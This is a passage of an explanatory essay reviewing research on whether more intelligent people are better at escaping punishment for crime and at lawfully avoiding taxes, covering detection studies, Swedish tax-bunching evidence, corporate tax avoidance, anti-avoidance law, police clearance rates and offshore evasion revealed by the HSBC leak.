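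If equal shares of high-scoring and low-scoring men in Finland committed felonies, differences in detection would have to make the low-scoring offenders 3.6 times as likely to be convicted. That is possible only if courts convicted fewer than about 28% of the high-scoring offenders, since the rate for the low-scoring ones can't exceed 100%. Many offences go unsolved, so this doesn't rule the explanation out. But if detection differed by a factor of 1.5, as in the invented example, low-scoring men would still have to offend at 2.4 times the rate of high-scoring men.

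Offending and the risk of arrest can also affect each other. Wright suggests that more intelligent people might be more confident of getting away with a crime and therefore more willing to commit one, much as Becker's model predicts. The difference in offending between more and less intelligent people would then be smaller than if everyone faced the same risk of arrest.

### What people say they have done

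One way round the problem is to ask people about their offences, including those the police don't know about. If intelligence only helped people escape, test scores would have no relationship with honest answers to such questions. These are some of the studies that Wright summarises:

| People studied | Source of crime data | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 4,552 Danish men | Police register | −0.19 |
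| 122 Swedish males | Official register | About −0.20 |
| 430 boys in Pittsburgh | Self-report | −0.22 |
| 257 students in San Diego, minor offences | Self-report | −0.08 |
| The same students, serious offences | Self-report | −0.16 |

The relationship still appears in self-reports, so detection can't be the whole explanation unless low-scoring people exaggerate their crimes or high-scoring people hide them. However, Wright says that across the research, IQ correlates somewhat more strongly with official records than with self-reports, which is what some difference in detection would produce.

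However, official records and surveys also cover different offences. The minor offences in San Diego included truancy and running away from home, which rarely lead to a criminal record. Their correlation with IQ was half that of serious offences such as robbery and car theft. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* reports that the link appears in both self-reported and recorded crime and seems stronger for violent and repeated offending. Official records might therefore show a stronger relationship simply because they contain more serious crimes.

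The evidence on verbal ability does not seem to support the idea that articulate offenders talk police officers out of arresting them. If they did, verbal scores should predict official records especially well, but Schwartz and colleagues found no sign in the Finnish records that verbal intelligence mattered more than mathematical or spatial intelligence. Verbal scores did stand out in self-reported offending among the Pittsburgh boys, with a correlation of −0.33 compared with −0.06 for non-verbal scores. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, but it is only suggestive because the countries and ages differ.

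### Direct tests of detection

According to the differential detection hypothesis, offenders with low intelligence test scores appear so often in crime records partly because the police catch them more often than other offenders. Moffitt and Silva (1988) tested this in *IQ and delinquency* with 13-year-olds from the Dunedin Study, which follows about 1,000 people born in one New Zealand city. The children fell into three groups: those with a police record for delinquency, those with no record who reported delinquency of similar amount and seriousness, and those with no history of delinquency.

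Moffitt and Silva tested whether less intelligent delinquents are easier to catch by comparing the IQs of delinquents with and without a police record. They found no significant difference between the two groups, though both had significantly lower IQs than the other children. They concluded that the results didn't support the hypothesis.

The result is strong evidence that differences in detection alone do not explain the link between IQ and arrest. Suppose the two groups of 1,000 in the example above have average IQs of 90 and 110. If equal shares of both groups offended and only the arrest rates differed, at 30% and 10%, the offenders who escaped arrest would have an average IQ of about 101, slightly above the non-offenders' average of 100. In Dunedin, the delinquents whom the police had missed had a lower average IQ than the non-delinquents.

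It is much weaker evidence against a modest difference in detection. With the original numbers, where detection differs by a factor of 1.5, the 80 arrested offenders would have an average IQ of 95 and the 220 who escaped arrest would average 97.3, a gap of only 2.3 points. In a study with 50 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 3 points, and the researchers would miss the real difference nearly nine times out of ten. They would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it, which is more delinquents than the whole Dunedin cohort could provide.

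Yun and Lee (2013), in *IQ and Delinquency*, used the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health (Add Health), a large survey of young Americans that includes a vocabulary test and questions about crime and arrest. They studied whether verbal IQ was related to self-reported arrests among persistent delinquents, and whether the effect of verbal IQ depended on how disadvantaged the offender's neighbourhood was. Restricting the comparison to repeat offenders is sensible, because people who commit no crimes can avoid arrest without being good at evading the police.

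Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018), in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, used the same survey and defined criminal success as committing crimes without being detected or arrested. People with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes. This is the most direct evidence for differential detection. A large survey can pick up a small difference, though, so higher verbal intelligence may not give an individual offender much protection.

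Something other than intelligence may also explain why some offenders avoid arrest. Yun, Cheong and Walsh (2013), in *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents*, found that delinquents who did better at school were less likely to be arrested, even after allowing for their self-control. They may have offended more cleverly, but a teenager in class all day also has less contact with the police than one hanging around a shopping centre.

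Many other studies can't separate differences in offending from differences in detection. Beaver, Schwartz and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligence is associated with criminal justice processing*, used Add Health data to link lower IQ with more contact with the justice system, from arrest to imprisonment. People with lower IQs could be offending more, getting caught more easily, or both. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth*, a five-year follow-up of young offenders, found that those with lower estimated IQs had more felony rearrests. It suggests that intelligence might protect people from making risky decisions, or might make the police less likely to catch them when they do.

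### Why the tests disagree

Moffitt and Silva reached a different conclusion from Boccio and colleagues, but both teams may be right about the people they studied. Most 13-year-olds have had little time to learn how to avoid the police, and their offences are often impulsive. Planning may matter more for older offenders. Moffitt and Silva, in New Zealand, used a Wechsler test, which covers several kinds of ability, whereas Boccio and colleagues, in the United States, measured only verbal ability.

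The studies also defined detection differently. The New Zealand researchers checked police records, but the Add Health participants reported their own arrests. A police record can include contact that never led to an arrest, and people can forget an arrest or decide not to mention it. Policing also differs between the two countries, so skills that help people avoid detection in one might matter less in the other.

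Frequent offenders also have many chances to be caught. The skilful offenders in the enforcement-chain example faced half the ordinary risk of punishment for each breach, yet about 46% of them would receive at least one penalty in ten breaches, compared with 72% of ordinary offenders. If researchers only ask whether someone has ever been in trouble with the police, differences in skill will therefore look smaller than they are. Counting arrests per offence would avoid this, provided people can remember how many offences they have committed.

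### Offenders with very high IQs

These studies provide little evidence about exceptionally intelligent offenders, because a sample of 1,000 will include only around 20 people with an IQ above 130, most of whom will have no serious offences to study. The criminologist James Oleson sought out such offenders for *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016). He surveyed people about 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide, and interviewed 44 of the respondents.

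Oleson compared 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 with 756 controls who averaged 115.4. The high-IQ group came from a society for people in the top 0.1% of scores, elite universities, and prisons in the United States and Britain. They reported higher prevalence, meaning that more of them had committed offences, and higher incidence, meaning that they had committed more of them. For white-collar crime, the share who had ever committed an offence rose by about 3 percentage points with each ten-point band of IQ. (This category is broad and includes copying copyrighted material, so it isn't all fraud.)

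The results most relevant to evasion concern eight types of violent offence, such as robbery, serious assault and kidnapping. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) found that the high-IQ group reported more offences and arrests than the controls but fewer convictions, and therefore fewer convictions per reported offence. If these answers are accurate, the high-IQ offenders were better at escaping punishment.

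The high-IQ group may not have been better at avoiding arrest. Suppose the controls report 200 offences, 10 arrests and 5 convictions, while the same number of high-IQ people report 400 offences, 12 arrests and 4 convictions. The high-IQ group then has fewer arrests per offence, 3% compared with 5%. With 25 arrests, it would have more, at just over 6%. In both cases, its convictions per offence are 1%, compared with 2.5% for the controls. So its advantage could come entirely from what happens after an arrest, when a good lawyer may matter as much as intelligence.

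The sample makes even that conclusion doubtful. Oleson recruited prisoners for the high-IQ group but not for the controls, and a few very active criminals can change a group's totals. If one prisoner reports 500 robberies and two convictions, he will greatly lower the group's convictions per offence even if everybody else in it is like the controls. Prisoners are also especially likely to have committed the most serious crimes. Oleson and Chappell found that offenders with higher IQs reported more robberies, homicides and kidnappings, but including prisoners only in the high-IQ group would tend to produce that result by itself.

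The controls weren't typical of the population either, with an average IQ one standard deviation above the general average, so the study mostly compares very high scores with fairly high ones. It can't show that offending rises with intelligence across the whole range, and it doesn't contradict the Finnish results, in which recorded crime falls as intelligence rises across most of that range.

The measurements also had problems. Oleson had to estimate some people's IQs from things such as education and occupation, and some participants answered "a few" or "many" instead of giving the number of offences. The high-IQ survey dates from 1997 and the control survey from 2004. Participants reported their own offences, arrests and convictions, and someone who enjoys the idea of being a criminal genius might exaggerate. The study is useful evidence that very intelligent people commit crimes, including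 serious ones, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how much better they are at getting away with them.

### Schooling and social class

Even in a sound comparison of arrests per offence, a difference that appears to be due to intelligence could be due to something correlated with it. Schooling is the hardest to separate, because intelligence affects how well people do at school and schooling affects their test scores. *Explaining relation between IQ and delinquency*, a study of 13-year-old boys from a high-risk sample, found that IQ and delinquency were still linked after controlling for race, class and how hard the boys tried on the test, and that school performance accounted for part of the link. One plausible explanation is that children who struggle at school become frustrated, stop caring about it and have less to lose by getting into trouble.

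Comparing only people with the same school results can remove part of the effect of intelligence on offending. It can also create a misleading link between the two. Of two boys with the same poor grades, one may find the work difficult while the other is more intelligent but skips school. If truancy leads to crime, the more intelligent boy may be more likely to offend because of his truancy, not his intelligence.

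Crime may also lower test scores. Wright mentions that this could happen through head injuries, drug use and dropping out of school. But this can't be the main explanation in the small Swedish study, because the boys' IQs at age three already correlated at −0.25 with their later recorded crimes.

Wright reports that the relationship between IQ and crime holds within social classes and racial groups, and comparisons between Swedish siblings help to rule out differences in family background. But this evidence is mainly about who offends or is convicted, so it doesn't show that class is irrelevant to who escapes punishment. An anonymous commenter on Thompson's post, who claims both a high IQ and a high social position, says that he has talked his way out of trouble with the police several times and that an expensive lawyer got him out of it twice. A survey would count all of these as an intelligent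 man avoiding conviction, even if his money or social position was the reason.

### Type of offence, policing and honesty

Two groups can have different arrest rates because they commit different crimes, even if they are equally good at evading the police. Suppose the police make an arrest for 30% of street fights and 5% of invoice frauds, whoever commits them. A group that commits 80 fights and 20 frauds can expect 25 arrests, while a group that commits 20 fights and 80 frauds can expect 10. The first group can expect two and a half times as many arrests, although its members are no worse at escaping. Intelligence may have helped members of the second group get jobs that let them send invoices, but that is different from helping them outwit the police. A fair test would compare people who commit the same offence.

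Policing can have a similar effect. Two equally careful drug dealers will face different risks if one lives on a street with regular patrols and the other in a quiet suburb. This is one reason to take neighbourhood disadvantage into account, as Yun and Lee did. Wright also suggests that police, judges and parole officers might treat offenders with low IQs more harshly, expecting them to reoffend. Intelligent offenders would then fare better partly because of other people's assumptions.

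Finally, all the direct tests rely on people admitting to crimes. In the invented example, 200 people in the lower-scoring group offend. If a quarter of them deny it, whether or not they have been arrested, a survey will find only 150 offenders. Dividing the 60 arrests in police files by 150 gives an arrest rate of 40% instead of 30%. If the higher-scoring group answers honestly, the difference in arrest rates will appear to be 2 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, and the difference in offending will appear to be 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. If the higher-scoring group lies instead, the error goes the other way, and a real advantage in avoiding arrest can disappear from the results. Skilled evaders have good reason to lie, since anyone who has spent years hiding a crime from the police may not want to admit it in a survey.

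## Lawful ways round a rule

The link between intelligence and lawful avoidance is easier to measure than the link between intelligence and evasion. People who avoid a rule lawfully have much less reason to lie in surveys than skilled evaders do, and researchers can find them in tax records without relying on what they report.

### Why written rules leave gaps

H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of why written rules leave some cases unsettled. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. A general word has a core of settled cases and a fringe where competent speakers disagree, which Hart called the "open texture" of language. Careful drafting can shrink the fringe but not remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and haven't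 decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee.

An avoider can work in this fringe but often doesn't need to. Suppose the council banned vehicles to keep the park quiet, and someone turns up with a brass band. A brass band is clearly not a vehicle, so the ban doesn't cover it, even though the noise defeats the ban's purpose. This kind of gap is safer to use because the avoider doesn't have to win an argument about what a word means.

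Lawmakers could write "no disturbing other visitors" instead. The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules and standards in a 1992 article. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of that to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so Kaplow expects them to be the better choice for things people do often. Millions of people file tax returns every year, and tax law consists largely of rules. But people who want to avoid a precise rule can also see exactly what it still allows.

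Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu argued in *Incomplete Law* (2003) that no lawmaker can write a law that settles every future case, so someone must have the power to fill the gaps. Courts fill them only after somebody brings a case. Regulators can act sooner, but they may stop harmless activities as well as harmful ones. An avoidance scheme keeps working until somebody closes the gap it uses, so finding gaps quickly helps less where the law adapts quickly.

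### A tax example

*The ability gradient in tax responsiveness* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2021) describes a Swedish tax break that shows how people can follow a rule's wording without serving its purpose. Sweden taxes income from work separately from income from capital. Between 2012 and 2016, people paid central government income tax on labour income above a threshold of roughly 414,000 to 434,000 kronor a year (about €41,000 to €43,000). In most years, this added 20 percentage points to the tax rate on income above the threshold. People who worked in their own companies could also take dividends from them, taxed at only 20% up to a limit.

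Suppose an owner has already paid himself a salary up to the threshold and his company has another 100,000 kronor of profit. If the tax on extra salary is 52%, he keeps 48,000 kronor by taking the money as pay. If he takes it as a dividend and company tax is 22%, the company pays 22,000 kronor, he pays 20% of the remaining 78,000, and he keeps 62,400. (Payroll contributions would make the salary look even worse.)

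A higher tax rate on large salaries is meant to make people who earn more from their work pay a larger share in tax. But someone who can decide how much of his income to call salary can pay less tax for the same work.

### The steps of avoidance

A person avoiding a rule lawfully has to notice a gap, understand it, rearrange his affairs to fit it, and defend the result if challenged. Intelligence probably helps with noticing, since many gaps appear only when someone reads together two provisions that the drafters never considered together. AI systems can also attempt this search. But intelligence helps the first person to find a gap far more than the thousandth, who can learn about it from others. For example, any Swedish accountant could have told the owner about dividends.

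To understand a gap in a rule, people have to work out whether they would gain from using it. In *Real or Evasion Responses to the Wealth Tax?*, Seim (2012) models this as mental effort: people ignore a tax if taking it into account would take more effort than the gain is worth. If the effort is smaller for more intelligent people, they will respond to taxes that others ignore. The model also implies that this difference shrinks as the potential gain grows, because a large enough gain is worth the effort for everyone.

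To avoid a tax lawfully by rearranging their finances, people need income or assets that they can rearrange. A nurse on a hospital payroll may understand the dividend rules perfectly, but she has no company to pay her a dividend. Intelligence might help her start one, but that is a slow and indirect way to avoid a tax. Defending the arrangement then takes good records, legal argument and often money.

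An offender escapes if any step in the enforcement chain fails, whereas an avoider must get all of his own steps right. An avoider with an 80% chance of success at each of the four steps succeeds overall 41% of the time, and one with a 90% chance at each succeeds 66% of the time. Because small advantages at each step multiply, intelligence could matter more for avoidance than for evasion, at least for people who do all the steps themselves.

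### Swedish conscripts and the income tax

Bastani and Waldenström tested whether more intelligent men respond more strongly to the income tax threshold. Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975 took tests of reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical comprehension when they enlisted for military service at about 18. Bastani and Waldenström sorted the men into tenths by their average score on the four tests and linked them to tax records from 2012 to 2016, when the men were between 37 and 65. About a third of men had no score, mainly because they weren't Swedish citizens, were chronically ill or were in prison.

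Bastani and Waldenström measured "bunching", a pile-up of people whose taxable income falls right at the threshold where the tax on the next krona jumps. The number of people normally changes smoothly from one income to the next, but some who would have declared a little more stop at the threshold. Comparing tax bills would have been misleading, because intelligent men also tend to earn more.

The calculation has three steps:

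1. Sort the men into bands 1,000 kronor wide by how far their income is from the threshold.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bands within 50,000 kronor of the threshold, leaving out those within 5,000. The curve estimates how many men would be in the omitted bands if the tax rate didn't change.
3. Subtract this estimate from the actual number of men in the omitted bands, and divide by the expected number in one band.

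The "excess mass" is the number of men above the curve's prediction, divided by the average number predicted per band. If the curve predicts 1,000 men in each of the 11 omitted bands, or 11,000 in total, and the records show 12,600, the excess mass is 1,600 / 1,000 = 1.6.

| Men, by test score | Excess mass | Extra men near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom tenth | 1.07 | 10% |
| Fifth tenth | 1.48 | 13% |
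| All men | 1.60 | 15% |
| Top tenth | 2.70 | 25% |

Bastani and Waldenström say the top tenth reacts twice as strongly as the average man and three times as strongly as the bottom tenth, but the ratios in the table are closer to 1.7 and 2.5. The gap between top and bottom is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. About three quarters of the increase comes between the fifth tenth and the top tenth.

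All of these responses are small, even those that are three times as strong as others. Economists measure them by elasticity, here the percentage change in taxable income when the share of extra income that people keep rises by 1%. The elasticities ranged from 0.007 to 0.018 across the ten groups. Even in the most responsive group, letting men keep 10% more of each extra krona would raise their taxable income by less than 0.2%. Bunching tends to understate people's responses, because many can't adjust their income precisely.

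### Which men responded

Some people responded to the high tax on extra work by working less, which isn't avoidance. Among wage earners, the bottom tenth didn't bunch at the threshold and the top tenth bunched slightly. Records of contracted hours show that wage earners at the threshold worked shorter hours than those on neighbouring incomes, mainly in the top fifth of test scores.

Self-employed men bunched many times more than wage earners. Bastani and Waldenström divided them into those who had incorporated their businesses and those who hadn't. Both groups bunched sharply, but bunching rose with ability only among the company owners. Men at the threshold were also more likely than men on neighbouring incomes to receive dividends of over 10,000 kronor, and this difference also rose with ability only among company owners. The rise came entirely from the low-tax dividends. Bastani and Waldenström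 conclude that the abler owners were very probably reclassifying labour income as capital income.

The study's most informative comparison is between the two kinds of owner. Men with unincorporated businesses also have a lot of control over their income, but Swedish law generally let them shift less of it to capital income, which was taxed at 30% instead of 20%. Their bunching did not rise with ability, although it should have if intelligence made people more responsive to every tax. Intelligence seems to have helped mainly where the law offered a profitable option that took some understanding to use.

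Several checks make it less likely that the test scores merely reflect some other trait. Height, fitness and grip strength had no clear relationship with bunching. Psychologists had also interviewed the conscripts and scored them on traits such as emotional stability and social maturity. These scores predicted bunching among wage earners but not among the self-employed. Adjusting for the length and subject of the men's education made little difference to the link between test scores and bunching. Adjusting for company ownership and dividends weakened it the most.

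Bastani and Waldenström think the results can be read as cause and effect, because the men took the tests decades before they filed the tax returns. That timing rules out tax planning as a cause of high test scores, but it doesn't rule out a common cause of both, such as growing up in a family that owned a company. Men with higher scores were also more likely to own companies, so the difference in the whole population partly reflects who had access to the low-tax dividends.

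The results for women are harder to explain by intelligence alone. Few women did military service, so Bastani and Waldenström used their school grades instead of conscript test scores. Bunching rose less steeply with grades among women than among men, even among company owners. Perhaps women with high grades were equally able to use the tax break but less interested. Grades also reflect effort, so they are a poorer measure of ability than the conscript tests.

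### The wealth tax study

An earlier study, Seim's *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2017), examined a different Swedish tax, the annual tax on net wealth repealed in 2007. The rate was zero below a threshold and 1.5% above it. According to Bastani and Waldenström, Seim compared men above and below the median on the same conscript tests and found no significant difference in bunching, although the estimate was higher for the more able half.

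Comparing the upper and lower halves could easily miss a pattern that is strongest at the very top. In Bastani and Waldenström's data, the top tenth's excess mass is two and a half times the bottom tenth's, but the upper half's would be only about one and a half times the lower half's, judging from the figures for the separate tenths. The lack of a significant difference in the wealth tax study is therefore weak evidence against their finding.

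In the 2012 working paper, Seim had concluded that more able men responded more. Depending on the method, a one-point rise in the tax rate reduced taxable wealth by 0.20% to 0.50% among men with high scores and by 0.05% to 0.32% among men with low scores. These ranges overlap and the later comparison wasn't significant, so the working paper isn't strong support for a link either.

The wealth tax also left room for something closer to evasion. Banks and other institutions reported much of people's wealth to the tax authority, but households had to declare the rest themselves. Among households without cars, Seim found an excess mass of 0.57 in taxable wealth but only 0.11 in the wealth institutions had reported. These households seem to have adjusted what they declared more than what they owned. About a third of the overall response came from understating the value of assets. Ability may have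 made less difference here because leaving an asset off a form takes less thought than setting up a company and splitting one's income between salary and dividends.

The working paper also looked at penalties, which is rare in this research. Men with higher test scores may have understood the tax better, but they didn't receive smaller fines than other men with similar wealth, income and apparent evasion. This result depends on the measure of evasion, which Seim inferred from how much people reduced their reported wealth. Some of those reductions may have been honest corrections.

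### Managers and company tax

A company can avoid far more tax than most individuals, and its managers can call on lawyers and accountants. In *The Role of Managerial Ability in Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Koester, Shevlin and Wangerin (2017) tested whether companies with more able managers avoid more, using the cash effective tax rate, which is the tax a company pays in cash as a share of its profit before tax. Companies at the upper quartile of managerial ability had rates 3.15% lower over one year, and 2.50% lower over five, than companies at the lower quartile. If these are proportional reductions, a company that would have paid 30% pays about 29%.

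The more able managers did more planning to reduce US state taxes, moved more income to tax havens (which can be lawful, unlike hiding one's own wealth offshore), claimed more research tax credits, and invested more in assets that qualify for early tax deductions. Only some of this defeats a rule's purpose, though accounting researchers often use "tax avoidance" for anything that lowers a company's tax rate. Governments offer research credits to encourage research, so a manager who does the research and claims the credit has done what the law intended.

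"Managerial ability" in these studies is an estimate based on company efficiency, not a manager's score on an IQ or other test. *Quantifying Managerial Ability* (Demerjian, Lev and McVay, 2012) measures how much revenue a company generates from its resources compared with the most efficient companies in its industry. If a retailer sells £100 million of goods, and the best retailer with similar stores and staff would sell £125 million, the first retailer's efficiency is 0.8. The paper then adjusts for company characteristics such as size, and attributes the part of efficiency they don't explain to the managers.

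What remains could include luck, a strong brand or a good location as well as skill. Plecnik and Wang (2020) point out that the score reflects how well managers at all levels use a company's resources. It also reflects their attitude to costs. *Does operational efficiency spill over onto the tax return?*, a conference paper with very similar results, treats tax payments as an inefficient use of resources. Managers who cut every other cost might cut tax as well, whatever their intelligence.

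Research on managers who did take tests gives another reason not to treat the score as IQ. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) found that Swedish chief executives' cognitive ability, other personal traits and height, as recorded when they were conscripts, were only weakly correlated with their pay, the size of their companies and the companies' policies under them. A chief executive's test score is therefore probably a poor guide to how the company behaves.

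Studies using the same ability score have also found the opposite. *Managerial Ability and Tax Avoidance*, a working paper on 7,001 American companies from 1988 to 2009, found that companies with more able managers avoided less tax. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about $1.05 million more in cash tax each year. When a company replaced a low-scoring chief executive with a high-scoring one, its tax avoidance fell relative to that of companies that replaced one low-scoring executive with another. *Managerial ability and tax aggressiveness* used the same measure and a similar comparison, and also found a negative relationship.

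The working paper argues that abler managers avoid less tax because they have more profitable uses for their time. It cites research in which each extra dollar spent on tax planning saved four dollars of tax, but a manager's time may earn the company even more elsewhere, and aggressive schemes also bring legal costs and damage the company's reputation. This resembles Becker's reasoning about crime, in which a person who can earn more lawfully has less reason to offend. Abler managers might be better at avoidance and still choose to do less of it. But the same score has produced opposite results for the same kind of tax, so neither result is a secure basis for a claim about intelligence.

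Appetite for risk may also matter. Deakin University's *Companies led by thrill-seeking pilot CEOs pay less tax* describes a study that used pilot licences to identify American chief executives who enjoy taking risks, and found that their companies paid less tax. A pilot licence is an odd measure of personality, and pilots surely differ from other executives in other ways, but the result fits the idea that inclination, and not just ability, affects how much a company does to reduce its tax.

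### Judging by purpose

Courts can respond to avoidance by interpreting a rule according to its purpose. In 1935 the highest courts of the United States and Britain took very different approaches. In the American case, Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares. She set up a second company, had the shares moved into it, and closed it within days so that she would pay less tax than if she had received the shares as a dividend. She had followed the wording of the law on company reorganisations, but the Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose.

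In Britain, the Duke of Westminster replaced part of his gardener's wages with payments under a legal deed, which he could deduct from his taxable income. The House of Lords allowed this, reasoning that people may arrange their affairs within the law to pay less tax. From the early 1980s, British courts became more willing to judge a series of artificial steps by their overall effect instead of separately.

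Many countries have passed general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. In Kaplow's terms, this adds a standard on top of the rules. Finding a gap in the wording becomes less useful, since the authorities may successfully challenge an arrangement that relies on it. But an intelligent adviser may still be better at predicting which arrangements a judge will accept.

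The strength of these rules depends on how legislators write them and how courts apply them. Britain's 2013 rule covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable way to act, so it applies to extreme schemes and not to ordinary tax planning. The Supreme Court of Canada decided two cases under the Canadian rule on the same day in 2005. It let one taxpayer keep the tax benefit of buying trailers and leasing them back to the seller, but it refused to let investors in the other case use losses they had effectively bought from an insolvent lender. Both sides in such cases have excellent lawyers, so intelligence alone evidently doesn't determine how a court will rule.

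Court cases show that these rules can defeat a scheme, but they are a poor guide to how much avoidance the rules prevent. A scheme that an adviser abandons for fear of a challenge leaves no record, and the authorities may never challenge a successful one. Countries also tend to change tax rates and disclosure requirements over the same years, so the effect of a general rule is hard to isolate.

Sweden has had a general law against tax avoidance since 1995, but it didn't stop company owners from taking low-tax dividends during the years that Bastani and Waldenström studied. Parliament had created the low rate itself, and a judge can hardly treat a dividend as an abuse when another part of the law encourages it. Bastani and Waldenström note that a 2006 reform made the conditions for the low rate much more lenient, and they cite research showing that dividends then increased, mostly through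 reclassified labour income. Parliament could reduce the advantage by changing the rates, and Bastani and Waldenström suggest a higher tax on capital income as one possibility.

### Paying for advice

A person who can't see a gap in the rules can pay an adviser to find it, explain it, draw up the documents and argue with the tax authority. The client then has little to do except sign and pay. The adviser can also design a scheme once and sell it to hundreds of people. If researchers compared those clients with people who hadn't bought the scheme, they might find a large difference in tax paid and no difference in intelligence.

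This is probably less of a problem in the Swedish income tax study than it would be elsewhere, because Bastani and Waldenström say that Swedes seldom use professional tax preparers. Company owners may be an exception, since many of them need an accountant anyway. An intelligent owner might also be better at choosing an accountant or asking the right questions.

The most intelligent advisers may also end up with the clients who have the most to gain from advice. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015) describes a study of Swedish auditors based on the expectation that, where audit firms compete, abler partners will get the most important clients. The study uses the auditors' scores as conscripts to test whether those with high IQs have larger clients and charge higher fees. Auditors don't necessarily plan taxes, but the same reasoning applies to tax advisers. A rich client of average intelligence could therefore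 have a cleverer tax plan than a brilliant teacher who fills in her own return.

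## What else decides who escapes

Taxpayers don't have to be clever if they can pay a clever adviser, and much the same is true of people who break the law. Whether they escape also depends on which law they break and who enforces it. These differences are large enough that someone comparing offenders carelessly could mistake them for the effect of intelligence.

### The offence and the police

American police "clear" a crime when they arrest someone and pass the case to prosecutors. They also clear it if they have identified the offender but can't make an arrest for a reason outside their control, such as the offender's death. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes in 2025 and 17.4% of reported property crimes.

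City figures show wider gaps between particular offences. New York City reports how many complaints its police cleared by arrest, and Washington's Metropolitan Police Department publishes its clearance rates.

| Offence | New York, first quarter of 2025 | Washington, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious assault | 74% | 63% |
| Murder or homicide | 52% | 85% |
| Robbery | 50% | 48% |
| Burglary | 38% | |
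| Grand larceny (more serious theft) | 14% | |
| Vehicle theft | 10% | |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the cities define some offences differently. Police also count old cases in the year they clear them, which is how Washington's clearance rate for knife homicides reached 136%.

New York police made an arrest for about three quarters of serious assaults and a tenth of vehicle thefts. Victims of assault see their attacker and often know him, while the owner of a stolen car usually doesn't see the thief. In the FBI's 2025 data, the offender was an acquaintance in 49% of assaults and a relative in about 22%. A car thief of low intelligence therefore probably had a better chance of avoiding arrest than a highly intelligent man who committed a serious assault.

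Clearance rates overstate the risk of punishment because they leave out unreported crimes and because an arrest may not lead to a conviction. If victims reported only half of all property crimes, a 17.4% clearance rate would mean that police cleared 8.7% of them.

The risk of being caught also changes over time. *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, by the newsletter writer jasher, uses the FBI's monthly data to show that the American murder clearance rate was about 60% before the Covid pandemic, fell to about 50% in 2021 and 2022, and then rose steadily until the end of 2025. In another post, *A Murder (Clearance Rate) Mystery*, jasher warns that the quality of the data makes the size of the recent improvement uncertain. Changes in police work, or in the kinds of murder people committed, are much more likely to explain the fall and rise than changes in murderers'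 intelligence.

### Hidden wealth

In 2007 Hervé Falciani, an engineer at HSBC's Swiss private bank, copied the records of all 30,412 clients. He gave the records to the French government, which shared them with other countries. *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2019) used them to study people whom ordinary tax inspections had missed. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish officials matched the clients to tax and wealth records, producing a sample of 520 households. Investigators in Denmark and Norway found that 90% to 95% of the account holders had not declared the income from their accounts.

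The leak is valuable because it didn't depend on which evaders the tax authorities suspected. Alstadsæter and colleagues compared it with data on 8,233 Norwegian and Swedish households that had admitted hiding assets under tax amnesties, which offer lower penalties to people who come forward.

| Position by wealth | Had an undeclared HSBC account | Used an amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% to top 1% | 0.03% | 0.78% |
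| Top 1% to top 0.5% | 0.07% | 2.83% |
| Top 0.5% to top 0.1% | 0.19% | 4.31% |
| Top 0.1% to top 0.05% | 0.38% | 8.16% |
| Top 0.05% to top 0.01% | 0.66% | 11.49% |
| Top 0.01% | 0.94% | 13.77% |

Of the richest 0.01%, with more than $44.5 million each, 0.94% had an undeclared HSBC account, about 13 times the rate among households with $2 million to $3 million. HSBC's Swiss bank held only about 2% of the world's offshore wealth, so if its clients were typical and used no other offshore bank, about half of the top 0.01% were hiding money somewhere. Account holders kept around 40% of their wealth in these accounts, so the top 0.01% would have been hiding about 20% of their wealth.

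Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that the top 0.01% evaded about 25% of the tax they owed. The estimate ranges from 20% to 30% under other plausible assumptions, and is 12% and 40% in two extreme scenarios. Random audits in Denmark found that less than 5% of tax went unpaid in every wealth group. Those audits couldn't detect most offshore evasion, but they covered the wages, pensions and domestic investments that make up most people's income. Employers and banks report these directly to the tax authority, so most people have little opportunity to evade.

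The standard economic model of tax evasion doesn't predict this pattern. In the model's simplest form, a person evades as long as the tax rate is higher than the probability of detection times the penalty. Very rich people are more likely to face an audit, so under this model they would evade less. The cost of hiding money doesn't explain why the moderately rich held back either, since a shell company (one that exists only on paper) cost a few hundred dollars.

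Alstadsæter and colleagues argue that this is because of how banks choose their clients. A bank that helps clients hide money earns fees on their wealth, but each extra client adds to the risk of a leak. It therefore does best with a few extremely rich clients, and private banks often require a minimum of $10 million or $20 million. Someone with $2 million may be turned away, however intelligent they are.

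The study has no test scores, so it can't show whether the evaders were more intelligent than other people with the same wealth. Very rich people may well have above-average scores, but intelligence probably doesn't differ enough within the top 1% to explain a 13-fold gap. Bastani and Waldenström have linked Swedish conscripts' scores to tax records, so it may be possible to test this directly by comparing the scores of evaders and non-evaders with equal fortunes.

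In the working-paper version, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2017) also found that evaders who used an amnesty didn't start lawfully avoiding more tax afterward. They may have had no special talent for reducing tax and relied on the bank, or they may already have been using every lawful method they knew.

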